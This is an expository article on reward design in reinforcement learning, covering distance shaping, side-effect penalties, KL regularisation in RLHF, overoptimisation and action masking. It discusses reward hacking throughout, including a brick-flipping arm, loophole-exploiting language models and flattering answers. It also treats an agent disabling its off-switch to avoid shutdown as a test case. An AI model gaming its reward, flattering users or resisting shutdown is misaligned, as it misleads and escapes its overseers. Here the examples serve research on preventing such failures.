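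If the threshold ε is too low, the agent explores without making much use of the distance, and if it is too high, the agent gets stuck as before. In the hardest U-shaped mazes, where almost every point on the route scores worse than the dead end, the method worked only with a carefully chosen ε. The method also defines success by the designer's distance, so it cannot help if that distance measures the wrong thing.

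### What the distance leaves out

In the pocket, the designer can solve both problems by measuring distance along the shortest open path. The agent then starts at distance 8, and every step out reduces it. Even with γ = 0.8, the total discounted penalty is 19.2 for leaving and 40 for staying. But path length doesn't account for other penalties. In the grid world of *Reward Shaping*, a penalty elsewhere on the grid gives one cell a lower value than its neighbour, even though the cell is closer to the goal.

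A distance penalty also ignores any feature that the distance doesn't measure. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a task in which two simulated hands stack two blocks. The reward depends on how far each hand is from its block and how far the blocks are from their target positions. None of these distances involves orientation, so an upside-down block in the right place isn't penalized. That may not matter for plain cubes, but Lego bricks have to be oriented correctly to connect.

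The flipped Lego brick comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They wanted a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the only reward was 1 for the finished stack, the arm learned nothing. They then added rewards of 0.125 for getting the fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm above the table. They also added two terms that grew smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached the other one. From the ordinary starting position, the arm learned the full task only when it received all of these rewards.

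The 0.25 was meant to reward a grasp. Popov and colleagues' table describes a height of 3 cm as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While designing the reward, however, they had measured the height from the wrong point, on the brick's bottom face, so the arm could earn the reward just by flipping the brick.

Krakovna and colleagues later clarified that this was a fixed reward for getting the bottom face above 3 cm and did not increase with height. This explains why the arm only flipped the brick. Stacking it upside down would have raised the face further, but it would have taken more work for the same reward.

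Popov and colleagues describe two other failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the arm would not stack the brick at all, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. The second failure resembles the pocket, since the agent has to accept a lower reward for a while to reach a higher one.

The arm also learned to stack the bricks without the intermediate rewards when each episode started at a random point along a run by a controller that could already do the task. Some episodes therefore began with most of the work done, and the reward for the finished stack was enough for the arm to learn within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This method needs a person or program that can already stack the bricks, so it is hard to use for a task that nobody can yet demonstrate.

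### Learning the distance

Few real tasks come with a map for calculating path length, but people can often supply a rough one. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten volunteers to choose subgoals for navigation tasks and used a potential that rises as the agent reaches each one. Their agents learned faster than agents with random subgoals or no shaping. In the pocket, the open end of the passage would be an obvious subgoal, even though it is further from the goal than the agent's starting point.

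Robotics researchers now often train a model to estimate progress from images or video. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. Some use the order of states in successful demonstrations, assuming that later states are closer to completion. In the pocket, this would roughly recover the path length, since a demonstration of the way out starts in the dead end and finishes eight steps later. Other methods learn to represent images so that the distance between two of them reflects how easily the robot can get from one state to the other.

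The choice of representation affects how far the robot can improve. *SRPO* (2025) compares a reward based on pixel similarity, one based on the general-purpose image model ImageBind, and one based on a representation of whole runs that captures physical regularities. The robot at first learned faster with the ImageBind reward than with the pixel reward, but its performance levelled off at around 85%. The reward based on whole runs gave the best results.

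Models trained only on successes may not detect mistakes. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that several existing reward models scored a robot as making progress when it handled the wrong object, even in simple pick-and-place scenes. In their system, one AI agent proposes a timeline of the events that matter to the task, and another checks and revises it before estimating progress. The system made fewer of these errors and produced better policies in simulation. *ARS* also reports that the system helped a real robot learn to fasten several screws on a replica of a washing-machine assembly line.

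Other recent systems address the same weakness during training. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses successful demonstrations to set the scale of progress, but also trains the model on comparisons within failed attempts. *Large Reward Models* (2026) includes a model that writes out a comparison of the physical situation in two images before it scores the change, so that the score depends on the objects rather than on superficial differences between the images.

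Progress is hard to judge from a single image, because the same scene can occur at different stages of a task. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a reward may improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate estimate of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. A designer therefore has to test the progress measure separately from the robot's performance, and include failed attempts that look successful, such as a neat grasp of the wrong object.

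## Penalties for distance from a reference state or policy

A designer can also penalise an agent for moving away from something. The household robot should tidy the kitchen without throwing out the letter under the newspaper, and nobody can list everything else it has to leave alone. But the designer can point to something acceptable, such as the kitchen as it would be if the robot did nothing, and subtract reward for any large departure from it:

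r(s, a, s′) − λ · d(s′, reference).

The weight λ sets how much reward a given departure from the reference must bring to be worthwhile. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty is meant to change which policy is best. Some versions compare states of the world, while others compare policies, as is standard in training language models.

### Counting what the agent can no longer reach

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that has to cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. They want the agent to go round the vase even though the reward doesn't mention vases. A rule against irreversible changes would achieve that, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A penalty for such changes would deter the agent from breaking the vase to take a slightly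 shorter path, but still let it break eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

Their measure, relative reachability, starts from how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs and γᵣ is a discount factor. R is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, and averages the losses over all states:

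d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max[R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0].

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more. In a gridworld test, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or down into a corner. Neither push was fully reversible, and agents with the simpler measure chose the corner. Agents with relative reachability pushed the box to the side, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

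The relative reachability penalty also levels off as damage accumulates, but more slowly. If an agent can break the vases in a room but not mend them, and there is no discounting, breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, because that vase is whole in half of them. Breaking the second vase adds a quarter, the third an eighth and the tenth about a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, but then somebody has to supply those values.

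### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designers notice mistakes in the reward and correct them. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. They therefore want the agent to preserve its ability to do well under other rewards, since the corrected reward isn't known in advance.

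In attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies auxiliary reward functions and the agent learns Q-values, Qᵢ, for each of them. The penalty for an action a is the total change in these values compared with ∅, the action of doing nothing for one step:

P(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then learns from

r(s, a) − λ · P(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where the division removes the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards.

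The auxiliary rewards do not have to resemble the intended objective. Turner and colleagues generated them by giving each state a random number between 0 and 1, and in one gridworld five such functions were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate into a corner. This works because the highest returns the agent can attain under different rewards tend to rise and fall together. A crate stuck in a corner lowers many of them at once.

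### Choosing the baseline

When the baseline is the agent's starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause, and so has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility.

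Comparing with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted removes this incentive to interfere, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent keeps receiving a penalty while the vase is whole. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

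The stepwise baseline addresses this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase. But the agent then has no reason to clean up after itself. Wiping up spilt paint makes other rewards easier to obtain, and attainable utility preservation penalises that like any other change.

The stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects, because a vase the agent has just put on the belt only breaks later. Both groups therefore simulate the agent doing nothing for some time after the action, and compare the result with a simulation in which it does nothing from the start of that step.

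Suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch before a shutdown, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch at once has a Q-value of 250. Waiting one step has a Q-value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1 when compared with waiting, but would be 250 when compared with being shut down.

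Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
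| Same, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Same, never-acted baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Same, penalising only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

As the row for losses shows, a penalty on losses alone does not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because the agent keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. Attainable utility preservation therefore penalises gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues note that this also discourages useful changes.

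If the penalty is large enough, the agent does nothing. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 it never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if, as λ falls, the agent becomes useful before it does damage.

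The evidence for both methods comes from tiny environments in which the agents had a lot of help. The version that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each penalty by how well the agent did on a hidden score that represented the designer's true preferences, and a designer with an incomplete reward doesn't have such a score. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from other models or simple checks, and adjusting λ during operation to meet a target failure rate.

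### Staying close to a reference policy

A language model's policy gives a probability to every possible response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model trained on their choices supplies the proxy reward. The reward model is most reliable on responses like those it learned from. Designers therefore penalise the policy, π, for departing from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the language model as it was before this training. The objective is to maximise

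E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref), where KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If nothing restricts the policy's form, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting it into the objective leaves

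β log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The policy affects only the last term, which is zero when π = π* and otherwise lowers the total.

Suppose a flawed answer has a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and a proxy reward of 10, while every other answer has a reward of 1. With β = 1, the flawed answer has a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰ = 22.0 and the others together have 0.999 × e = 2.7, so the trained model gives the flawed answer 89% of the time. With β = 2, the weights are 0.15 and 1.65, and the share falls to 8%, which is still about 80 times the share before training.

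The flawed answer is the more likely output when β is below about 1.3. This threshold depends on the size of the reward model's error. If the flawed answer had a reward of 20, it would make up 93% of outputs even with β = 2. A designer therefore can't choose a safe β without some idea of how wrong the reward model can be.

### Too much optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on labels from this model, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against those proxies.

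As the policy moved further from the reference policy, the true score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the true score was close to d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it was close to d(a − b·d), which peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

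Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one did not measurably improve the true score at any given distance from the reference. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve of true score against distance, as ending training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### When a small distance allows a large error

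*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It shows that the KL penalty can give no protection when this error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose that under the reference policy the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million gains as much by giving them only 0.001% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With ever larger errors, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at almost no distance from the reference, while nearly all its answers stay the same. In the closed form, Z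 becomes infinite, so no policy is best however large β is.

However, if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one they found scored only about 1.9 above the reference average. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. However, they tested only two models and could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

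Light tails don't explain why Gao's curves fall. Kwa and colleagues think the curves probably fall because the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose the reward model judges excellent and terrible answers accurately but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, even if the errors average to zero. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

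### Penalising unusual situations

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes two changes to the penalty. The first is to compare the states that the policies reach as well as the actions they take. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward counts the cost of insulin, so the agent learns to give slightly less than the reference policy does. Each dose is close to the reference dose, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which give the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state or state-action pair.

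They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of μ(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) − 1 over the new policy's occupancy measure, μ. It grows with the probability ratio, whereas the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that ratio. A policy that always gives the flawed answer from the earlier example has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999. The chi-squared divergence also works in the heavy-tailed example, where it is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second.

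The case for this penalty rests on a theorem. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ, above zero, in the situations that the reference policy visits. Then, with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

For example, if ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the theorem guarantees real improvement only when the proxy return rises by more than 0.44 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can provide such a guarantee.

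They tested the penalties in several simulations, each with a proxy reward known to go wrong. These are the median true rewards over five training runs:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
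| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Measuring distance by occupancy made the largest difference in the glucose task. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited did best, at −10.24. For a chatbot that gives a single response, occupancy and action penalties are equivalent. There the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a small difference given how much the KL runs varied. The results use the best weight found for each penalty, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way.

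### Limiting the direction of change

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction in which training can change the model's parameters. They found that between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of parameter change shifted much more in a training run that learned to exploit a loophole than in one that did not.

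Their method begins with a short period of supervised training on clean data. For each weight matrix, they take the K main output directions of the resulting change as the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

U Λ Uᵀ G,

where the diagonal matrix Λ gives more weight to the directions that mattered more in the clean training. This removes every part of the update that lies outside the K directions.

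They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. With ordinary training, the true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. With K = 5, it was still 0.529 after two passes. A smaller K delayed the model's use of the loophole longer but also limited its learning more.

This is a preliminary study of one model and one kind of loophole. All the runs used the same very small KL coefficient, 0.001, so they don't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have worked as well. Part of the delay may also come from smaller updates, since the projection discards much of the gradient and the comparison did not include a lower learning rate.

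### The argument for staying close

These methods all rely on three assumptions, each of which can fail separately: the reference is acceptable, the measure of distance tracks harm, and a good policy lies near the reference. If all three hold, an agent that improves its reward while staying close to the reference should do well.

Doing nothing is not always an acceptable reference, because a car on a winding road would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it only makes sense for driving. A reference policy can also behave badly already. Suppose a language model flatters the user in 30% of its answers, and the reward model gives those answers a reward of 3 and all others 1. With β = 2, the share of flattering answers rises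 to 54%, although the same penalty kept the rare answer with a reward of 10 to a share of 8%. The KL penalty works best against behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows.

The measures of distance correspond only loosely to harm. Suppose an agent based on a language model deletes a customer's database once in a thousand tasks, where the reference policy would do so once in a million. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is about 0.006. If the agent instead opens every answer with a greeting that the reference policy uses 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6. The chi-squared divergences are about 1 and 99, which gives the same ranking. Both measure how unusual the behaviour is under the reference policy, so they can penalise a harmless change more than a harmful one. KL is also an unreliable way to compare how much different methods have optimised a policy. Gao and colleagues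 found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference in KL than best-of-n sampling did for a similar improvement.

Whether there is a good policy near the reference depends on how good the reference already is. In the closed form, an excellent answer with a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 10 gets the same probability as the flawed one, so raising β to suppress the flawed answer also suppresses the excellent one. The resulting loss can be large. In the pandemic task, the best penalised policy scored −10.24, not far above the reference policy's −12.26, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

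A designer can weaken the penalty to let the policy move further from the reference, but then needs a more accurate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to go. In their model, the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, and the largest possible gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Each additional nat of useful distance therefore takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The square-root formula fitted their experiments well, which used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges.

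## Action masking and why it speeds learning

An action mask is a rule, m(s, a), that equals 1 if the agent may take action a in state s and 0 if it may not. The agent gives every action with m(s, a) = 0 a probability of zero. A penalty only makes an action less attractive, so the agent can still choose it, and usually has to choose it many times before it learns not to.

In the corridor of 101 cells, a mask on "left" cuts the coin-tossing agent's average trip to the goal from 7,550 steps to 50.

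An MDP already defines the set of actions available in each state, A(s), so in theory a mask adds nothing. Designers need masks because a neural network has a fixed number of outputs, which forces them to combine the actions of all states into one list. Most actions on that list are unavailable at any given moment. In the video game Dota 2, the list has 1,837,080 entries (Huang and Ontañón, 2022, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*). One of them might be to buy an item that the agent can't yet afford.

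Masking actions that do nothing only saves the agent from trying them. Designers can also mask actions that would work but are dangerous or unwanted, and the mask then becomes part of the objective. A mask doesn't change the best possible return if it keeps at least one optimal action in every state. Unlike a potential, a badly chosen mask can make the goal unreachable. For example, an agent in the pocket behind the wall could never get out if the mask blocked every move that increases its distance to the goal.

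### What the mask does to the gradient

A policy network usually outputs a score for each action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits, l, into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b).

To mask an action, the program replaces the action's logit with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax. The exponential of that number is effectively zero, so the probabilities of the other actions sum to 1 and keep their original proportions. The agent then samples from this new distribution.

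Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with a single state and four actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All four logits start at 1, and the third action is invalid. A policy gradient algorithm raises the log-probability of the action that the agent took, in proportion to the return that followed. If the agent took the first action, the probabilities and the gradients for the four logits are:

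| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 (invalid) | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The masked logit gets a gradient of zero, so training neither raises nor lowers it.

Huang and Ontañón argue that the masked update is still a correct policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The update is therefore a policy gradient for the masked policy, which is the one the agent follows.

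A programmer can easily make the mistake of sampling from the masked probabilities but computing the gradient from the unmasked ones, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. In the example, this would lower the logit of action 2 by 0.25 times the learning rate, although the agent could not have chosen that action.

### Masks against penalties

The usual alternative to a mask is an invalid-action penalty, a negative reward for choosing a disallowed action. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent had to harvest resources, and it received a reward of 1 when a worker collected a resource and another 1 when the worker brought it back to base.

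An action in this game has eight components, including which unit acts, what it does and which unit it attacks. There are about 2.4 million combinations on a map of 4 × 4 cells and about 3 billion on one of 24 × 24. Usually only the base and one worker could act, so a randomly chosen cell on the largest map contained one of them just one time in 288. The mask covered only the choice of acting unit and attack target, so the agent could still give a valid unit an impossible order.

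They trained the agents for 500,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient algorithm. These are the average returns over the last ten episodes, for four training runs each:

| Method | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of −0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of −0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
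| Penalty of −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Naive mask | 59.61 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 38.50 |
| Mask, removed after training | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

The right penalty worked as well as the mask on the smallest map, but no penalty brought the return above 1 on the larger maps. The masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of the training time on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, the penalised agents took 1.57% to 3.43%, and those with a penalty of −1 took the longest.

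Most agents with a negative penalty learned to stop selecting invalid units, but they still harvested almost nothing, probably because the safest way to avoid a penalty was to give a valid unit a harmless order. Without any penalty, the agents on the largest map selected an empty cell about 198 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. A designer therefore has to find a penalty that discourages invalid actions without discouraging exploration, and none of the four sizes did so on the larger maps.

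Naive masking did surprisingly well. On the smallest map, the agent even learned to cross to the other side for extra resources. But its policy changed much more from one update to the next, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for correct masking.

### How training without a mask suppresses valid actions

Wasted attempts explain part of the difference. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) describe another cause in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Suppose an agent has to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend", which works nowhere else. While the agent explores the corridor, training lowers the probability of "descend" there. Because the network uses the same parameters for every location, the probability also falls at the staircase before the agent has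 ever reached it. When the agent does reach it, it may hardly ever try "descend".

Their analysis assumes that each logit is a linear function of the state's features, l_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a. In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the activations of the last hidden layer, and w_a holds the weights for action a. It also uses the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Let a be "descend" and s* the staircase. With a learning rate of η, each training step before the agent reaches s* lowers the logit of a there by

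κ = η φ(s*) · E[π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)],

where the average runs over the states that the agent visits. Let K be the sum of these reductions so far. If all n actions started out equally likely, then

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n.

The proof uses the fact that the changes to the logits in any state add up to zero, so when the logit of "descend" falls by K, the others must rise by K in total. Because the exponential function is convex, the softmax denominator then can't be smaller than it was at the start, which gives the bound. With 43 actions, for example, lowering the logit by 5 in total reduces the probability from 0.023 to at most 0.00016.

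The bound requires that the features of the staircase overlap with those of the corridor, so that κ is positive, and that "descend" has a negative advantage wherever it is invalid. Zabounidis and colleagues assume only that an invalid action is worse than the best valid one, which does not guarantee a negative advantage. For example, if two valid actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, an invalid one has 0.8, and all three are equally likely, the average is 0.6. The invalid action then has an advantage of 0.2, so training at first makes it more likely.

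In practice, the advantage of an invalid action will often be negative. If the action leaves the state unchanged and brings a penalty p ≤ 0, its Q-value is p + γV(s), so its advantage is p − (1 − γ)V(s). With γ = 0.99 and V(s) = 10, the advantage is −0.1 without a penalty and −1.1 with a penalty of −1. The penalty makes the suppression eleven times as strong, which may be part of why the largest penalty did worst in µRTS.

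Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decline as exponential in the number of training steps. That holds only while κ stays roughly constant, but κ depends on the action's current probability in the corridor, so each step lowers the action's logit by less as the action becomes rare there.

They measured the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which usually five to eight are valid. "Descend" works only on a ladder, after the agent has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing it in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. "Open door" showed the same pattern in MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks.

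Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, to keep the probability of any action from falling close to zero. In the conference version of the paper, Zabounidis and colleagues call this bonus "reactive rather than preventive". It has no direct effect in states the agent hasn't visited, and once the agent visits them, it counteracts the suppression of an action only after that action's probability has become small enough.

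Suppression delays learning more than it limits the final result. After a billion steps in Craftax, the strongest unmasked agent had a return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked one. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent finished slightly ahead, with 19.2 to 18.9. The large gap in µRTS is therefore probably due partly to the short training, which gave the penalised agents little time to recover.

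### Taking the mask away

A masked agent never learns which actions are invalid, because it gets no gradient from them. This doesn't matter as long as the mask is available wherever the agent runs, which is usually true in a simulator but may not be on a real machine.

It is also easy to leave the mask out by accident. SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, a software implementation, applies the mask automatically during training, but afterwards the user has to supply it at every step and use a special evaluation function to test the agent properly.

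In µRTS, removing the mask after training reduced the return from 40 to between 17 and 34. On the largest map, the unmasked agents selected an empty cell about 150 times per episode. They still did far better than the agents trained with penalties on every map except the smallest.

The drop was much larger in Craftax, where the return fell from 45.6 to −0.9 without the true masks. An agent that achieved nothing and lost nine points of health would get the same score, since each lost point reduces the reward by 0.1.

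Zabounidis and colleagues found a likely reason in the network's features. In masked agents, the features of states where an action was valid correlated at 0.8 or more with those of states where it wasn't, so the network hardly distinguished the two. They therefore added an output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid, and trained these outputs alongside the masked policy. When the true mask is unavailable, the agent uses these predictions instead.

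Some mistakes in a predicted mask matter more than others. If the policy would never choose an action anyway, it makes no difference whether the mask allows it. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore weighted each training example by how much an error would change the policy's probabilities. These are the returns in Craftax for their largest network:

| Training | Run with true masks | Run without true masks |
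|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and predictor, unweighted | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and predictor, weighted | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The predictor's score of 43.2 is close to the 43.9 of the agent that trained without a mask, so the predictor doesn't help here if a designer only cares about the final score without true masks. With the simplest network, the predictor scored higher, 28.6 to 26.9. People can also inspect the predicted mask and correct it, although they need the true masks to train the predictor.

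The same agent scored 5.6 points higher with true masks than with predicted ones, even though the predictor was about 99% accurate. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the gap to the switch to predicted masks, because the policy had trained only with true ones. They also advise designers to focus on accuracy for rarely valid actions, such as descending, because an error there can stop the agent's progress.

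Factory scheduling raises the same problem, because a scheduler assigns jobs to machines and each job's operations must happen in a fixed order. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) uses an ordinary mask for external events such as machine breakdowns. For the fixed rules of the workshop, it also tests giving invalid actions a negative gradient, so that the policy learns the rules itself. If the suppression argument is right, a gradient against an operation while it is invalid may also make it less likely later, when it is valid.

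### Masks that the designer can't write down

Sometimes computing the mask takes a lot of computation, even during training. If an agent designs a building one change at a time, checking whether a change is permissible may require a long simulation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies how quickly an agent can learn the mask by trying actions.

In this model, an episode lasts H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and an invalid action ends it. An action is valid if its score, φ(s, a) · u, is positive. The agent knows the d features in φ but not the weights u. Each attempt reveals the exact score, which gives the agent one linear equation for the d unknown weights. After at most d informative attempts, the agent knows the mask for every relevant action.

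They measure the cost of learning by the regret, the total reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy. Over T episodes, every algorithm has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least

(H/4) · min(T, d − 1).

The proof of the lower bound on regret uses a room with many doors, only one of which opens. The agent can only try them at random, and it loses the whole episode with each wrong door. A simple algorithm comes within a constant factor of this bound. It keeps every mask that fits the observations so far and acts as if the most favourable one were true, which limits its regret to at most H · min(T, d). With H = 10 steps per episode, d = 16 features and T ≥ 16 episodes, the lower bound is 37.5 and the upper bound is 160.

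This optimistic algorithm can still lose reward unnecessarily on easier problems. Suppose that some of the wrong doors lead to a chain of rooms in which the agent earns almost the full reward, and that it can test another door at the end of the chain while losing little reward. The optimistic algorithm never goes back to the chain, because any untried door might be slightly better. Reboul and colleagues propose an algorithm that plans its tests and would use the chain, so its regret grows roughly with H plus d instead of H times d. In simulations with random ten-state problems, the two algorithms performed about equally when they started without prior knowledge. The planning algorithm usually did better when both already knew the mask of a similar task.

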